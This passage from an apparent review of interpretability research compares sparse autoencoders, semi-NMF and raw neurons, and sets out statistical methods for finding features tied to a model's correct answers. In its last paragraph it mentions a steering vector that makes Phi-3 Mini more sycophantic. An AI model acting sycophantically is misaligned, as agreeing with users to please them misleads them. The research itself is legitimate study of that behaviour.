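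They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. For several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additional weight matrices. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better.

The comparison with LoRA is loose because LoRA was scored on Wu and colleagues' original concepts, and the forum tags may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. Still, their selected latents beat random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so better labels cannot explain the whole gain.

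Selecting latents by F1 alone worked almost as well as also considering their effect on the output. This suggests that, for topics, latents associated with a label often influence it too. Correctness is a different kind of label because it depends on the question, the options and what the model has learned.

These results weaken the case for semi-NMF as a better steering method, because Shafran and colleagues used random SAE latents. A study of correct answers would select its features with labels, so the relevant comparison, which neither paper includes, is between the best SAE latents and the best semi-NMF features.

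### A comparison with thousands of features

*DUNE* compares semi-NMF with autoencoders at equal size, but only in models that process images. Its semi-NMF had 6,144 features for 768 dimensions, so it could in principle represent superposition.

To measure interpretability, three AI judges saw the nine images that most activated a feature from one method next to nine for a feature from another, and chose the more coherent set. A "prediction score" measures how well a single concept predicts the feature's activation on new images. The results for two vision transformers were quite different:

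| Vision model and method | Comparisons won | Prediction score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, semi-NMF | 78% | 25.7 | 57% |
| DINOv2, TopK autoencoder | 47% | 26.7 | 89% |
| DINOv2, BatchTopK autoencoder | 53% | 30.0 | 89% |
| ImageNet-21k model, semi-NMF | 47% | 14.6 | 67% |
| ImageNet-21k model, TopK autoencoder | 55% | 34.1 | 87% |
| ImageNet-21k model, BatchTopK autoencoder | 53% | 34.4 | 88% |

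On DINOv2, the judges preferred semi-NMF to every other method, including the paper's own, but on the other model it lost more comparisons than it won. Even on DINOv2, semi-NMF scored lower than the original neurons (55.9 against 59.9) on a measure based on how similar a feature's top 30 images are.

The autoencoders reconstructed activations much better than semi-NMF in both models. When reconstructions replaced the activations in DINOv2, its accuracy at classifying images fell from 84.3% to 78.3% with semi-NMF and to 82.2% with a TopK autoencoder. Part of the gap may be because semi-NMF could use only a subsample of the tokens. Still, a factorisation with interpretable features may leave out information the model needs, which is a concern for a study of correct answers.

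The paper's own method avoids reconstruction error. It takes the inputs that most activate a neuron and clusters them by which neurons in the preceding layer were responsible for the activation. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among several subunits, one per cluster, so that the subunits always add up to the original neuron. On MLP outputs in Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, the subunits were best at one of four interpretability tests, and some autoencoders beat them on the other three. These language-model tests did not include semi-NMF.

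### Are raw neurons good enough?

Arora and colleagues questioned whether one needs new features at all. In their subject-verb agreement experiment, they also compared neurons with Llama Scope latents. To measure how well a small set of units preserved the model's preference for the right verb, they used

faithfulness = (m_set − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. The full model gives m_full. Keeping only the chosen units, with all others at their average values, gives m_set, and setting all units to their averages gives m_none. If these are 5, 4.6 and 1, faithfulness is 0.9.

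The researchers couldn't test every possible set of units, so they ranked units by estimated importance. When they ranked them with integrated gradients, a standard method, they needed somewhat more neurons than latents. Integrated gradients changes the input's activations in small steps and averages the slope of m across them, which makes it noisy in deep models. The researchers then switched to RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their current values so that a single slope is enough. With RelP, neurons did as well as autoencoder latents, even though the latents had an advantage. A set of latents could include the reconstruction error, which contains everything the autoencoder missed, as one extra unit.

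They also studied questions that require two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the neurons related to Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the correct capital to the state.

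This is compatible with superposition, which concerns how many features share the neurons across all kinds of text. Arora and colleagues measured how many neurons matter for one kind of behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so a set of 200 is about 0.04% of them. Each of those 200 may also belong to hundreds of other features that are unrelated to verbs. The weekday experiment is a small example of such sharing, in which one group of neurons takes part in seven features.

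The result counts against the idea that each feature is spread evenly over most of a layer. It also removes one argument for autoencoders, that explanations in terms of neurons would be too large. A search for features associated with correct answers should therefore include individual neurons as a baseline, since the autoencoder adds little if its best latent does no better than the best neuron.

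### Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

If an autoencoder finds the features that a model really uses, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match those in one autoencoder to those in the other. They used an algorithm that pairs latents one-to-one and maximises the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. A feature counts as shared if both runs pair the same two latents and both similarities are at least 0.7.

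The two autoencoders trained on an MLP output in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of their features. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. The researchers then trained more on Pythia, bringing the total to nine, and about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Latents that many seeds shared had better explanations on average, but some that appeared in only one were also easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Given this explanation, a language model could tell with 87% accuracy which texts activated the latent, yet the latent's similarity to its partner in the other autoencoder was just 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run would find.

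The overlap depends on the settings. It fell when the researchers used more latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders with an L1 penalty had found more than 90% overlap.

The threshold of 0.7 is strict. Random directions in Llama's MLP output are almost perpendicular, so latents with a similarity of 0.5 are still clearly related. Autoencoders trained with different seeds may also divide the same structure differently. On one of Llama's number circles, for example, one autoencoder might have a latent for 1 to 3, while another has a latent for 2 to 4. Paulo and Belrose mention non-linear features as one possible explanation for the differences between seeds.

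Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful description of the activations but not a complete list of the model's features. In a study of correct answers, a strong association with one latent is therefore evidence only about that autoencoder until it is reproduced with another seed. A public autoencoder may not have a version trained from a second seed. The Google DeepMind team told them that all Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed, so agreement between those autoencoders is weaker evidence than agreement across seeds would be.

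### Autoencoders on random models

A different check is to train an autoencoder on the activations of a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they randomised all the weights, and in another they kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they kept the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

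They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model explain them. A judge then saw texts with some tokens highlighted and used the explanation to decide whether the latent was active on those tokens. In many settings, the judge did about as well for random models as for trained ones. In the control, it did little better than chance.

The text itself may explain why an autoencoder can find sparse, easily described latents in a random network. Each word occurs rarely, and the network still turns the same word into similar activations. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. However, Bricken and colleagues' interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also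 saw a clearer gap between trained and random versions of their smaller models.

A clear description of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned it. The same problem could affect the concept-detection scores of semi-NMF features, since many of these features may also reflect single words. Shafran and colleagues did not test random models, but their steering and weekday experiments are better evidence because they measure effects on a trained model's predictions.

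### When the sparsity is wrong

Setting L0 too low or too high can also make an autoencoder find wrong directions. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three equally common tokens have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the last of which contains both features. Each token then has 4/3 active features on average. The autoencoder has two latents and no biases.

If L0 is 1, the true directions reconstruct the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly but capture only one of the two features in (1, 1), which leaves a squared error of 1. If the second latent's direction is instead a mixture of the two features, (0.71, 0.71), the latents reconstruct (1, 0) and (1, 1) exactly and turn (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5), for a squared error of 0.5. Training will therefore favour the mixture, because its error is lower.

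If L0 is 2, the true directions reconstruct all three tokens perfectly, but so do latents along (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1), for example, if both are active on every token. The reconstruction error therefore does not favour the true features. The true directions are the unique perfect solution only when L0 is exactly 4/3.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the general argument in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), and conclude that L0 is too low in most commonly used autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen found that autoencoders with low and high L0 steered about equally well, perhaps because a latent that mixes two related topics can still push the text towards either. Mixing could do more harm in a study of correct answers than in steering. If "the question is short" and "the model knows the answer" often occur together, a single latent may combine them, which would make its association with correctness hard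 to interpret.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger autoencoders often replace a general latent with several specific ones. This is called feature splitting, and it makes associations with correct answers harder to find. Suppose a model gets 70% of all questions right, but 90 of 100 chemistry questions. If one latent is active on all 100, a result at least this good would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times. If ten latents are each active on ten of the questions, and the model gets nine right in each group, a result at least as good for any one latent would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

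Absorption is more troublesome because it leaves gaps in a latent that otherwise seems to have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose mention an example from Chanin and colleagues in which one latent stands for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The first latent may not activate on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty explains why, since it is smaller for one latent that fits well than for two. If the two features have perpendicular directions s and l of length 1, the activation for "lion" is s + l. The penalty is 2λ with two separate latents, but only 1.41λ with a single latent in the direction (s + l)/√2. The autoencoder therefore reduces the penalty if the "lion" latent also covers the initial letter and the general latent switches off. In a TopK autoencoder, this also frees a place for another latent.

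A latent for "the model recalls this fact" could have similar gaps on the facts that come up most often. It would then miss many correct answers even though the model represented the property on all of them. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their MLP autoencoders, but researchers had mostly used the absorption test on the residual stream, so the test may not work well for MLP layers.

### What semi-NMF shares

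The number of features in semi-NMF plays the same role as the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder. When Shafran and colleagues reduced it step by step from 400 to 50, features for particular weekdays merged into broader ones for the middle or end of the week. They suggest that feature splitting reflects how the model builds specific concepts out of shared neurons, and is not necessarily a fault of autoencoders. The logit changes for weekdays support this, because both the general and the specific groups had the expected effects. If so, there is no single correct number of features. Using more features usually raised the concept-detection scores, but lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

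This version of semi-NMF has no L0 setting, but one must choose what fraction of neurons each feature keeps. Keeping 10% instead of 1% reduced the best layer's steering score in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.45 to 0.34. The incentive for absorption should be weaker, because the method has no penalty on coefficients and so doesn't penalise using two features instead of one. An L1 penalty on the coefficients, as in *DUNE*, would bring the incentive back. Shafran and colleagues did not test for absorption.

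Semi-NMF also depends on its starting values. *DUNE* ran each method three times on the same DINOv2 activations and matched the features between runs. The average similarity was 77% for semi-NMF, 81% for a TopK autoencoder and 59% for a BatchTopK one. It was 13% for autoencoders with a plain L1 penalty, although Paulo and Belrose had found them more stable than TopK on GPT-2. The L1 autoencoder in *DUNE* explained less than half the variance, so it may have trained badly.

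Shafran and colleagues started semi-NMF in three ways on Llama-3.1-8B and got steering scores of 0.41, 0.45 and 0.47 in the best layer. The three sets of features were therefore about equally good, but they may not have been the same, because two runs could produce entirely different features with the same average score.

Repeating a factorisation of 1,000 exam questions takes much less compute than training another large autoencoder, so researchers could run it from many starting points and keep only the features that recur across runs. This would remove features that depend on the starting values, but not those that every run finds because the number of features is wrong or because the questions happen to share some irrelevant property. To detect those, researchers would have to vary the number of features and factorise a different set of questions.

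## How to pick out features that go with correct answers

Sparse autoencoders and semi-NMF produce their features without the answer key, so researchers have to pick out the answer-correlated ones afterwards.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are well suited to finding concepts that nobody has named in advance. An autoencoder supplies a long list of concepts, and one can then check which of them predict an outcome, such as how many readers engage with a headline. Correct answers are a similar case, because we know which answers are correct but not which properties go with correctness. Simpler methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations, usually work better for detecting a concept that is already known. If the only aim is to predict whether an answer is right, a probe on the raw activations is still the strongest baseline.

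### What makes a feature answer-correlated

Let c be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let a be a feature's activation on that question at a fixed site and token position. The feature is answer-correlated if

P(a | c = 1) ≠ P(a | c = 0)

that is, if its activation has a different distribution on right answers than on wrong ones. The difference can go in either direction. It also depends on the model, the prompt and the set of questions. A feature for algebra is answer-correlated on an exam that mixes algebra with history if the model is better at one of them, but it may not be on an exam that contains only algebra.

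Some studies have the model read a question followed by an answer, and label whether that answer is true rather than whether the model's own answer is correct. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Confidence Manifold*, mainly with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions with true and false answers to each. A model may represent an answer as false and still give it when asked, so the two labels can pick out different features.

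A feature can meet this definition because its activations track some other property that tends to accompany correct answers. Checking for this requires examples where the property is present but the answer is wrong, or absent but the answer is right.

### Four look-alikes

A feature for the content of an answer, such as "Paris", can correlate with correct answers simply because the model knows a lot about Paris. Suppose the model answers "Paris" to 20 questions and gets 19 right. The question it gets wrong, such as where NATO has its headquarters (Brussels), can help distinguish a Paris feature from a feature for correctness. The Paris feature is just as active on this question as on the other 19, but the correctness feature should behave as it does on other wrong answers.

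Confidence is harder to separate from correctness, because confident answers are more often right. We can test for the difference with confident mistakes, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, which many TruthfulQA questions invite. Cho and colleagues sampled five answers to each TruthfulQA question, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all five agree. The average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and entropy separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58. On ordinary exam questions, measures of confidence predicted correctness about as well as probes did, so a confidence feature could easily be mistaken for a correctness feature on those questions.

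One remedy is to compare only answers of similar confidence. One test in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) does this by using only right and wrong answers that the model gave with a probability of roughly 0.7 or more. Another remedy is to subtract the model's confidence from the label. A right answer with a probability of 0.9 then counts as 0.1, and a wrong answer with the same probability counts as −0.9. If the model gets 90% of such answers right, these values average to zero, so a feature that tracks only confidence does not correlate with the new label. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) selects latents by their correlation with a residual correctness label, to bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

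A feature that tracks a question's topic or difficulty also predicts correctness whenever the model does better on some questions than on others. Comparing right and wrong answers within one subject, such as chemistry, controls for topic, because a chemistry feature is active on all of these questions and so its activity can't predict which ones the model gets right. The best way to control for difficulty is to use questions that the model gets right with the options in one order and wrong in another, since the question is equally hard both times.

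This second test rules out features on the question's tokens when the question comes before the options. Information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations on those tokens are the same whatever order the options are in. A feature there can reflect how likely the model is to know the answer, but it can't distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one on the same question.

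Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* how large such differences between questions can be. They grouped prompts by task, answer and number of tokens, and compared prompts only within each group. When they instead pooled all the prompts of a task, differences between the groups accounted for most of the typical probe coefficient.

The last look-alike is a feature for the format or the option letter. If the model tends to choose A when it is unsure, a feature for "the answer is A" goes with wrong answers. You can test for this by moving the correct option from A to C on a question that the model gets right both times. The move changes the letter feature but should not change a correctness feature. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) ranked latents by their correlation with success, and the latents it selected on multiple-choice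 tasks were mainly features for structured output.

### From questions to a table of activations

The first step is to label the answers. On a multiple-choice exam, researchers can take the letter with the highest logit, but a letter often has several tokens, for example with and without a space in front. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore combine the logits of all tokens for the same letter:

z_letter = log Σ e^(logit of token)

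Suppose the two tokens for A have logits of 5.2 and 2.0, and the two for B have logits of 5.0 and 4.9. The token with the highest logit belongs to A, but the combined scores are 5.24 for A and 5.64 for B, so the answer counts as B. A person or another model has to judge free-text answers, and any mistakes they make end up in the labels.

The next choice is which token position to use. This is usually the last token before the answer, when the model has processed the whole question but has not started its answer. Another option is to take a feature's highest activation over a longer stretch of text, such as all the options or everything the model writes. *CorrSteer* does this for tasks with longer answers. Taking the maximum can make text length a confounder. A feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens has about a 10% chance of being active at least once in 10 tokens, but about a 63%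 chance in 100 tokens. If the model writes more when it gets the answer wrong, this feature will appear to go with wrong answers.

Researchers can also read activations on the text of the correct option, but they need the answer key to know which option that is. The resulting features therefore can't predict correctness on questions without a key.

The studies of correctness described here use activations from the residual stream. Finding the features that a particular MLP layer contributes requires repeating the search on that layer's hidden activations or output.

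The third step is to turn each activation vector into feature values, either by running the autoencoder's encoder or by solving for the coefficients of a factorisation. It makes sense to discard features that are active on very few questions. If the model gets 70% of the questions right, a feature active only on right answers must be active on about 20 questions to be significant at the 0.001 level (0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008). A feature active only on wrong answers must be active on just six (0.3^6 ≈ 0.0007). When a model is mostly correct, features for errors are therefore easier to detect than equally rare features for success.

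### Scoring each feature

Suppose a latent is active on 210 of 700 right answers and on 30 of 300 wrong ones. The simplest score is the difference in firing frequency, where the firing frequency f is the share of questions on which the latent is active:

s = f_right − f_wrong = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used this score to find latents that distinguish people, films, cities and songs that a model can recall facts about from ones it can't. The score doesn't depend on how strongly the latent is active.

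The t-statistic takes strength into account. It divides the difference between the two average activations by its standard error:

t = (μ_right − μ_wrong) / √(σ²_right / n_right + σ²_wrong / n_wrong)

Here μ is the average of the activations in a group, σ is the standard deviation of those activations and n is the number of answers in the group. If the example latent's activation is always 1 when it is active, t is 0.20/0.0245, or about 8.2.

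*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) uses a variant that calculates μ and σ from only the non-zero activations. It scores the example latent as zero, because the latent is equally strong in both groups when active. It therefore finds different features from the frequency score, which the paper also uses. But the formula still divides by the total number of answers in each group, which makes t about three times too large for a latent that is active on 10% of answers.

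The Pearson correlation between activation (a) and correctness (c), which *CorrSteer* uses, measures much the same thing as the ordinary t-statistic. It is practical for large searches because it needs only the running sums of a, a² and a × c for each latent, so there is no need to store the activations.

For a single feature, with right answers i and wrong answers j, the AUROC is

AUROC = (number of pairs with a_i > a_j + ½ × number of ties) / (n_right × n_wrong)

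Most latents are inactive on most questions, so there are many ties at zero. For a latent that is either off or on at a fixed strength, the formula reduces to

AUROC = ½ + (f_right − f_wrong)/2

The example latent has an AUROC of 0.60. Its t-statistic of 8.2 makes it almost certain that the latent correlates with correct answers, but it predicts them only weakly. Conversely, AUROC can understate how informative a rare latent is when active. A latent that is active on 2% of right answers and no wrong ones has an AUROC of just 0.51, even though the answer is right whenever it is active.

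Sparse logistic regression scores all features together. It models the probability of a right answer as

P(c = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + …))

and chooses the weights that minimise the prediction error plus λ(|w_1| + |w_2| + …). The penalty sets most weights to zero, and the features that keep a weight form the selection. This can find features that are useful only in combination, like the neurons in the four-token example, none of which separated the answers alone. But if two features are nearly identical, the regression may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. A weight of zero is therefore no proof that a feature is unrelated to correctness. Researchers should also rescale the features to equal variance first, because the penalty otherwise favours features with large activations.

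### Comparing coefficients in a factorisation

With semi-NMF, researchers should factorise activations from right and wrong answers together. Factorising each group separately would give two sets of features that might not match, so coefficients would not be comparable across the sets.

The closest precedent is EMBER, a method that Suslik and colleagues developed to erase a concept from a language model. After factorising sentences about the concept together with neutral ones, they compare each feature's coefficients between the two. The comparison leaves out tokens that occur in both kinds of sentence. For feature i, the score is

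ρ_i = (average coefficient on concept tokens) / (average coefficient on neutral tokens)

They apply the same score to token embeddings and to MLP hidden activations, and keep features with a ratio above 2.

A language model then checks the remaining features in two stages. It first describes what a feature's top tokens have in common without being told the concept, and then judges whether the description fits the concept. The concept is withheld at first because a model told that it is Harry Potter might link words like "wizard" and "magic" to the books even if the feature is about magic in general. In Gemma-2-2B, an average of 28 features per concept passed both checks, out of 2,600 across all layers, when the top tokens were those with the highest coefficients.

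For exam questions, one would replace the concept and neutral tokens with the final tokens of questions answered correctly and incorrectly. The ratios will probably be smaller, since right and wrong answers come from the same exam, while texts about Harry Potter and neutral texts have different vocabularies. The groups should also be similar in size, because the factorisation minimises the total squared error. With 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, features that describe the right answers can reduce that error more.

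The ratio is a convenient filter but a poor final score. It is unstable when the average in the denominator is close to zero, and one question with a very large coefficient can push it above 2. A coefficient that is 1 on 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 0 on the rest, has a ratio of 3 but an AUROC of only 0.60. It is safer to calculate the AUROC of the coefficients as well.

### Screening 425,984 latents

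Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and an autoencoder with 16,384 latents for each of them gives 425,984 latents. Suppose we test every latent and select those with a p-value below 0.001. If none is related to correctness and the tests are calibrated, so that a p-value below 0.001 occurs by chance once in 1,000 tests, we will still select about

425,984 × 0.001 ≈ 426

latents. If 100 latents really are related to correctness and we find all of them, the list will contain about 526 latents, and 81% of them will be false positives.

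The best scores in such a search look high even if they are due to chance. Among this many independent features with no relation to correctness, the highest t-statistic is typically about 4.7. The two latents that Tahimic and Cheng selected by t-statistic from all 26 layers scored 5.1 and 5.7, so these scores alone are weak evidence of a link to correctness. With 700 right and 300 wrong answers, the highest AUROC among the same number of unrelated features would be about 0.59 if they were active on every question.

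The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For an overall level of 0.05, each latent needs a p-value below 0.00000012. Cho and colleagues applied this correction to 24,576 latents from the middle of GPT-2, and 307 passed, far too many to be due to chance. But the strongest correlation was only 0.238, so no latent explained more than 6% of the variance in the labels. Latents associated with true answers responded to names, numbers and specific facts, while those associated with false answers responded to hedging and abstract concepts. These descriptions seem to fit the content and style of the answers more than their correctness.

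The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than necessary for a list of candidates. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected features, to a chosen level q. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and selects the first k features. With q = 0.1, up to about 10% of the selected features are expected to be false positives.

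Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses another method, called knockoffs. For each latent, it generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the label. A sparse logistic regression then receives both the originals and the copies, and latent j scores

W_j = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its copy|

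An unrelated latent is equally likely to do worse or better than its copy, so the number of scores below −τ estimates how many unrelated latents score above τ. One then picks the lowest threshold τ for which the estimated share of false positives is at most q. With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 Pythia-70M latents as related to whether film reviews were positive or negative.

Failing the test is not evidence that a latent carries no relevant signal, though Enkhbayar concludes this about the other 75%. The copies also rely on activations following a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for latents that are usually zero. The test covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, so it may have left out rare but reliable ones.

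All these corrections assume that the original p-values are right, which they won't be if researchers treat several versions of a question as separate questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues present each question with three prompt templates and four option orders, which makes 12 versions. In the worst case, both the activation and the outcome are the same in all 12, and counting them separately makes t-statistics about √12 ≈ 3.5 times too large. A search at p = 0.001 would then select about 146,000 unrelated latents instead of 426. Researchers can avoid this by averaging over the versions of each question, or by using a test that treats them as one group.

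### Confirming the selection on new questions

Chance findings tend to vanish on new data, so researchers should select features on one set of questions and measure them on another. A latent that reached an AUROC of 0.59 by luck will fall back to about 0.5 on the second set. All versions of a question must be in the same set, as in the experiments of Cho and colleagues and of Nourbakhsh and colleagues. Otherwise a feature that only responds to a particular question will seem to predict whether the answer is correct.

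Every choice that uses the labels should be made on the first set, including the choice of layer and of the threshold above which a feature predicts success. Some of these choices matter more than others. When Cho and colleagues chose the layer and number of dimensions for their probes in a separate inner step, the AUROC changed by at most 0.026 in the two models they report. But they chose among a few dozen layers, and choosing among 425,984 latents leaves much more room for luck.

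Testing a feature on held-out questions from the same exam doesn't show whether it tracks correctness or just a topic the model knows well. If the model is good at chemistry, a chemistry feature will predict right answers just as well on the second half of the exam as on the first.

### The F1 trap

F1 can make a useless feature look good, because a constant prediction can score highly. If a share p of the answers is wrong, always predicting "wrong" has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

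F1 = 2 × p × 1 / (p + 1) = 2p / (1 + p)

This is 0.67 if half the answers are wrong, 0.82 if 70% are and 0.95 if 90% are.

In Tahimic and Cheng's study, the model solved 29.9% of the programming problems, so always predicting failure would have given an F1 score of 0.82. Their best latent for detecting wrong code also scored 0.82, with a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an AUROC of about 0.6. These figures imply that it labelled about 98% of the programs as wrong. At this threshold it was no better than rejecting every program, although they call it a reliable error detector.

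They also conclude that the model represents errors better than success, because their latent for correct code had an F1 of only 0.50. But that is slightly better than the 0.46 from always predicting "correct". The latents for correct and incorrect code had similar AUROCs, and the gap in F1 mostly reflects how rare correct programs were. Studies that report F1 should therefore also report the score of the best constant prediction.

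### Matched controls

Controls are needed to rule out features that track something else that tends to occur with correct answers, because statistical corrections only account for chance associations. A matched control changes one thing and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

Reordering the options shows whether a feature's activation depends on the letter of the correct option. To measure this, Nourbakhsh and colleagues take the feature's activation on each order of a question and subtract its average over all orders of that question. They then calculate the share of the remaining variance explained by the correct letter. Suppose a feature's activation is 4 when the correct option is A and 0 when it is B, C or D. The average is 1, so subtracting it leaves 3, −1, −1 and −1. If every question shows this pattern, the letter explains all of the remaining variance.

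A feature that tracks correctness can also get a high score if the model's accuracy depends on which letter is correct. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time when the correct option is A and 60% of the time otherwise, such a feature will be more active when the correct option is A. It is therefore better to compare right and wrong answers separately for each correct letter. Reordering the options also produces questions that the model gets right in one order and wrong in another. These questions are the best available test of whether a feature tracks more than difficulty.

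Rewording the prompt helps check whether a feature is responding to format. For example, the options can be written as "A.", "(A)" or "A:", and the prompt can end with "Answer:" or "The correct option is". A feature that goes with right answers under one wording and wrong answers under another is probably responding to the wording.

Shuffling the labels shows how good a score the entire search can produce by chance. Researchers randomly reassign the "right" and "wrong" labels among the questions, keeping the number of each the same, then repeat the search and record the best score. If the real best score beats 990 of 1,000 shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. This works even if the latents are correlated or mostly zero. Shuffling only among questions on the same topic makes the test stricter. It preserves the link between topic and accuracy, so a feature that tracks only the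 topic will score about as well with shuffled labels as with real ones.

Comparing the selected features with random ones shows whether the selection helped. A probe on 100 random latents may predict correctness quite well, because many latents carry a little information about the topic or the model's confidence. The random latents should come from the same layer as the selected ones and be active about as often. *CorrSteer* includes shuffled labels and random features among its controls.

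Selected features can beat random ones without being specific to correctness. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the attention heads and MLP layers that matter for each of six tasks. On most tasks, removing these parts hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing the parts that mattered for a different task hurt almost as much. With one method of finding the parts, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. A search for correctness features could likewise compare them with features selected in the same way for another label, such as whether the question is long.

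## How well the selected features predict correct answers

Some studies predict whether a model's own answer is right, others whether an answer from a data set is right, and a few whether a question can be answered. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026), which detects factual errors from raw activations, adds that factual errors, reasoning errors and contradictions of a source text are also not interchangeable. A good score on one label is therefore only weak evidence that the same features would predict another well.

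The studies also use different models and data, but they all analyse residual stream activations, so the features they find may not come from an MLP layer.

### Probes on raw activations

The baseline for the selected features' predictions is an ordinary probe on the raw activations, which many papers call dense because almost none of their entries are zero.

Such probes can be very accurate when the model is given the answer. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was given a question or claim with a true or false answer, and a linear probe classified the answer as true or false from the residual stream at its last token. The probe's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, 0.92 to 0.96 on FEVER, a set of claims that Wikipedia supports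 or refutes, and above 0.99 on HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with made-up ones. The best layers were near the middle of Llama and Mistral and about two thirds of the way through Qwen. A probe with hidden layers had an AUROC at most 0.01 higher.

These scores are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best layer and each data set had at most 400 items, a fifth of which were used for testing.

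Pairing a true and a false answer to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation for the results. Aiersilan also tried methods that sample several new answers and measure how much they vary. These methods don't use the supplied answer, so they can't distinguish the true answer from the false one, and their AUROCs were between 0.43 and 0.54.

But pairing doesn't rule out differences between the answers themselves. On HaluEval, a measure of how widely the first layer spreads its attention had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the accompanying passage supports the answer. The first layer has done very little processing, though, so the measure may instead reflect something superficial, such as the length of the answer. If so, the same superficial difference could also explain part of the probe's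 near-perfect score on HaluEval.

Predicting whether a model's own answer will be right seems to be harder. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. They trained probes on the last layer's residual stream before the model had written anything. The probes' AUROC was 0.61 to 0.87 for instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for Llama models without this tuning. Probes on middle layers did better than those on the last layer. Reading the activations one token later raised the AUROC for instruction-tuned models by just 0.005 on average, so almost all the information the probe could use was there before the answer.

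Yeom and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.974 to 0.999 for the probability that instruction-tuned models gave to the correct option. Calculating this probability requires the answer key, so it is not a fair baseline for probes. It also nearly determines the label, because with four options the model's top choice must be right if the correct option's probability is above 0.5 and wrong if it is below 0.25. A fair baseline is the probability of the option that the model chose. Cho and colleagues found that such measures of confidence did about as well as probes on ordinary exam questions.

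Another of their results suggests that a feature for "the model knows the answer" would predict correct answers imperfectly. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers to short factual questions, the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to a first token of the correct answer, and the share was higher in larger models. Most of these cases are ambiguous, because a model that writes "Adam" may continue with "Levine" instead of "Smith". In 3% to 10% of wrong answers, however, the model gave the correct answer that much probability but started with a different token.

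### One feature as a judge of answers

The blog post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes a latent in Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, that seemed to respond to correct answers. The researchers found this latent, number 45142, when they approximated a steering vector as a sum of a few latents from layer 20 of the residual stream. The steering vector made the model more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user).

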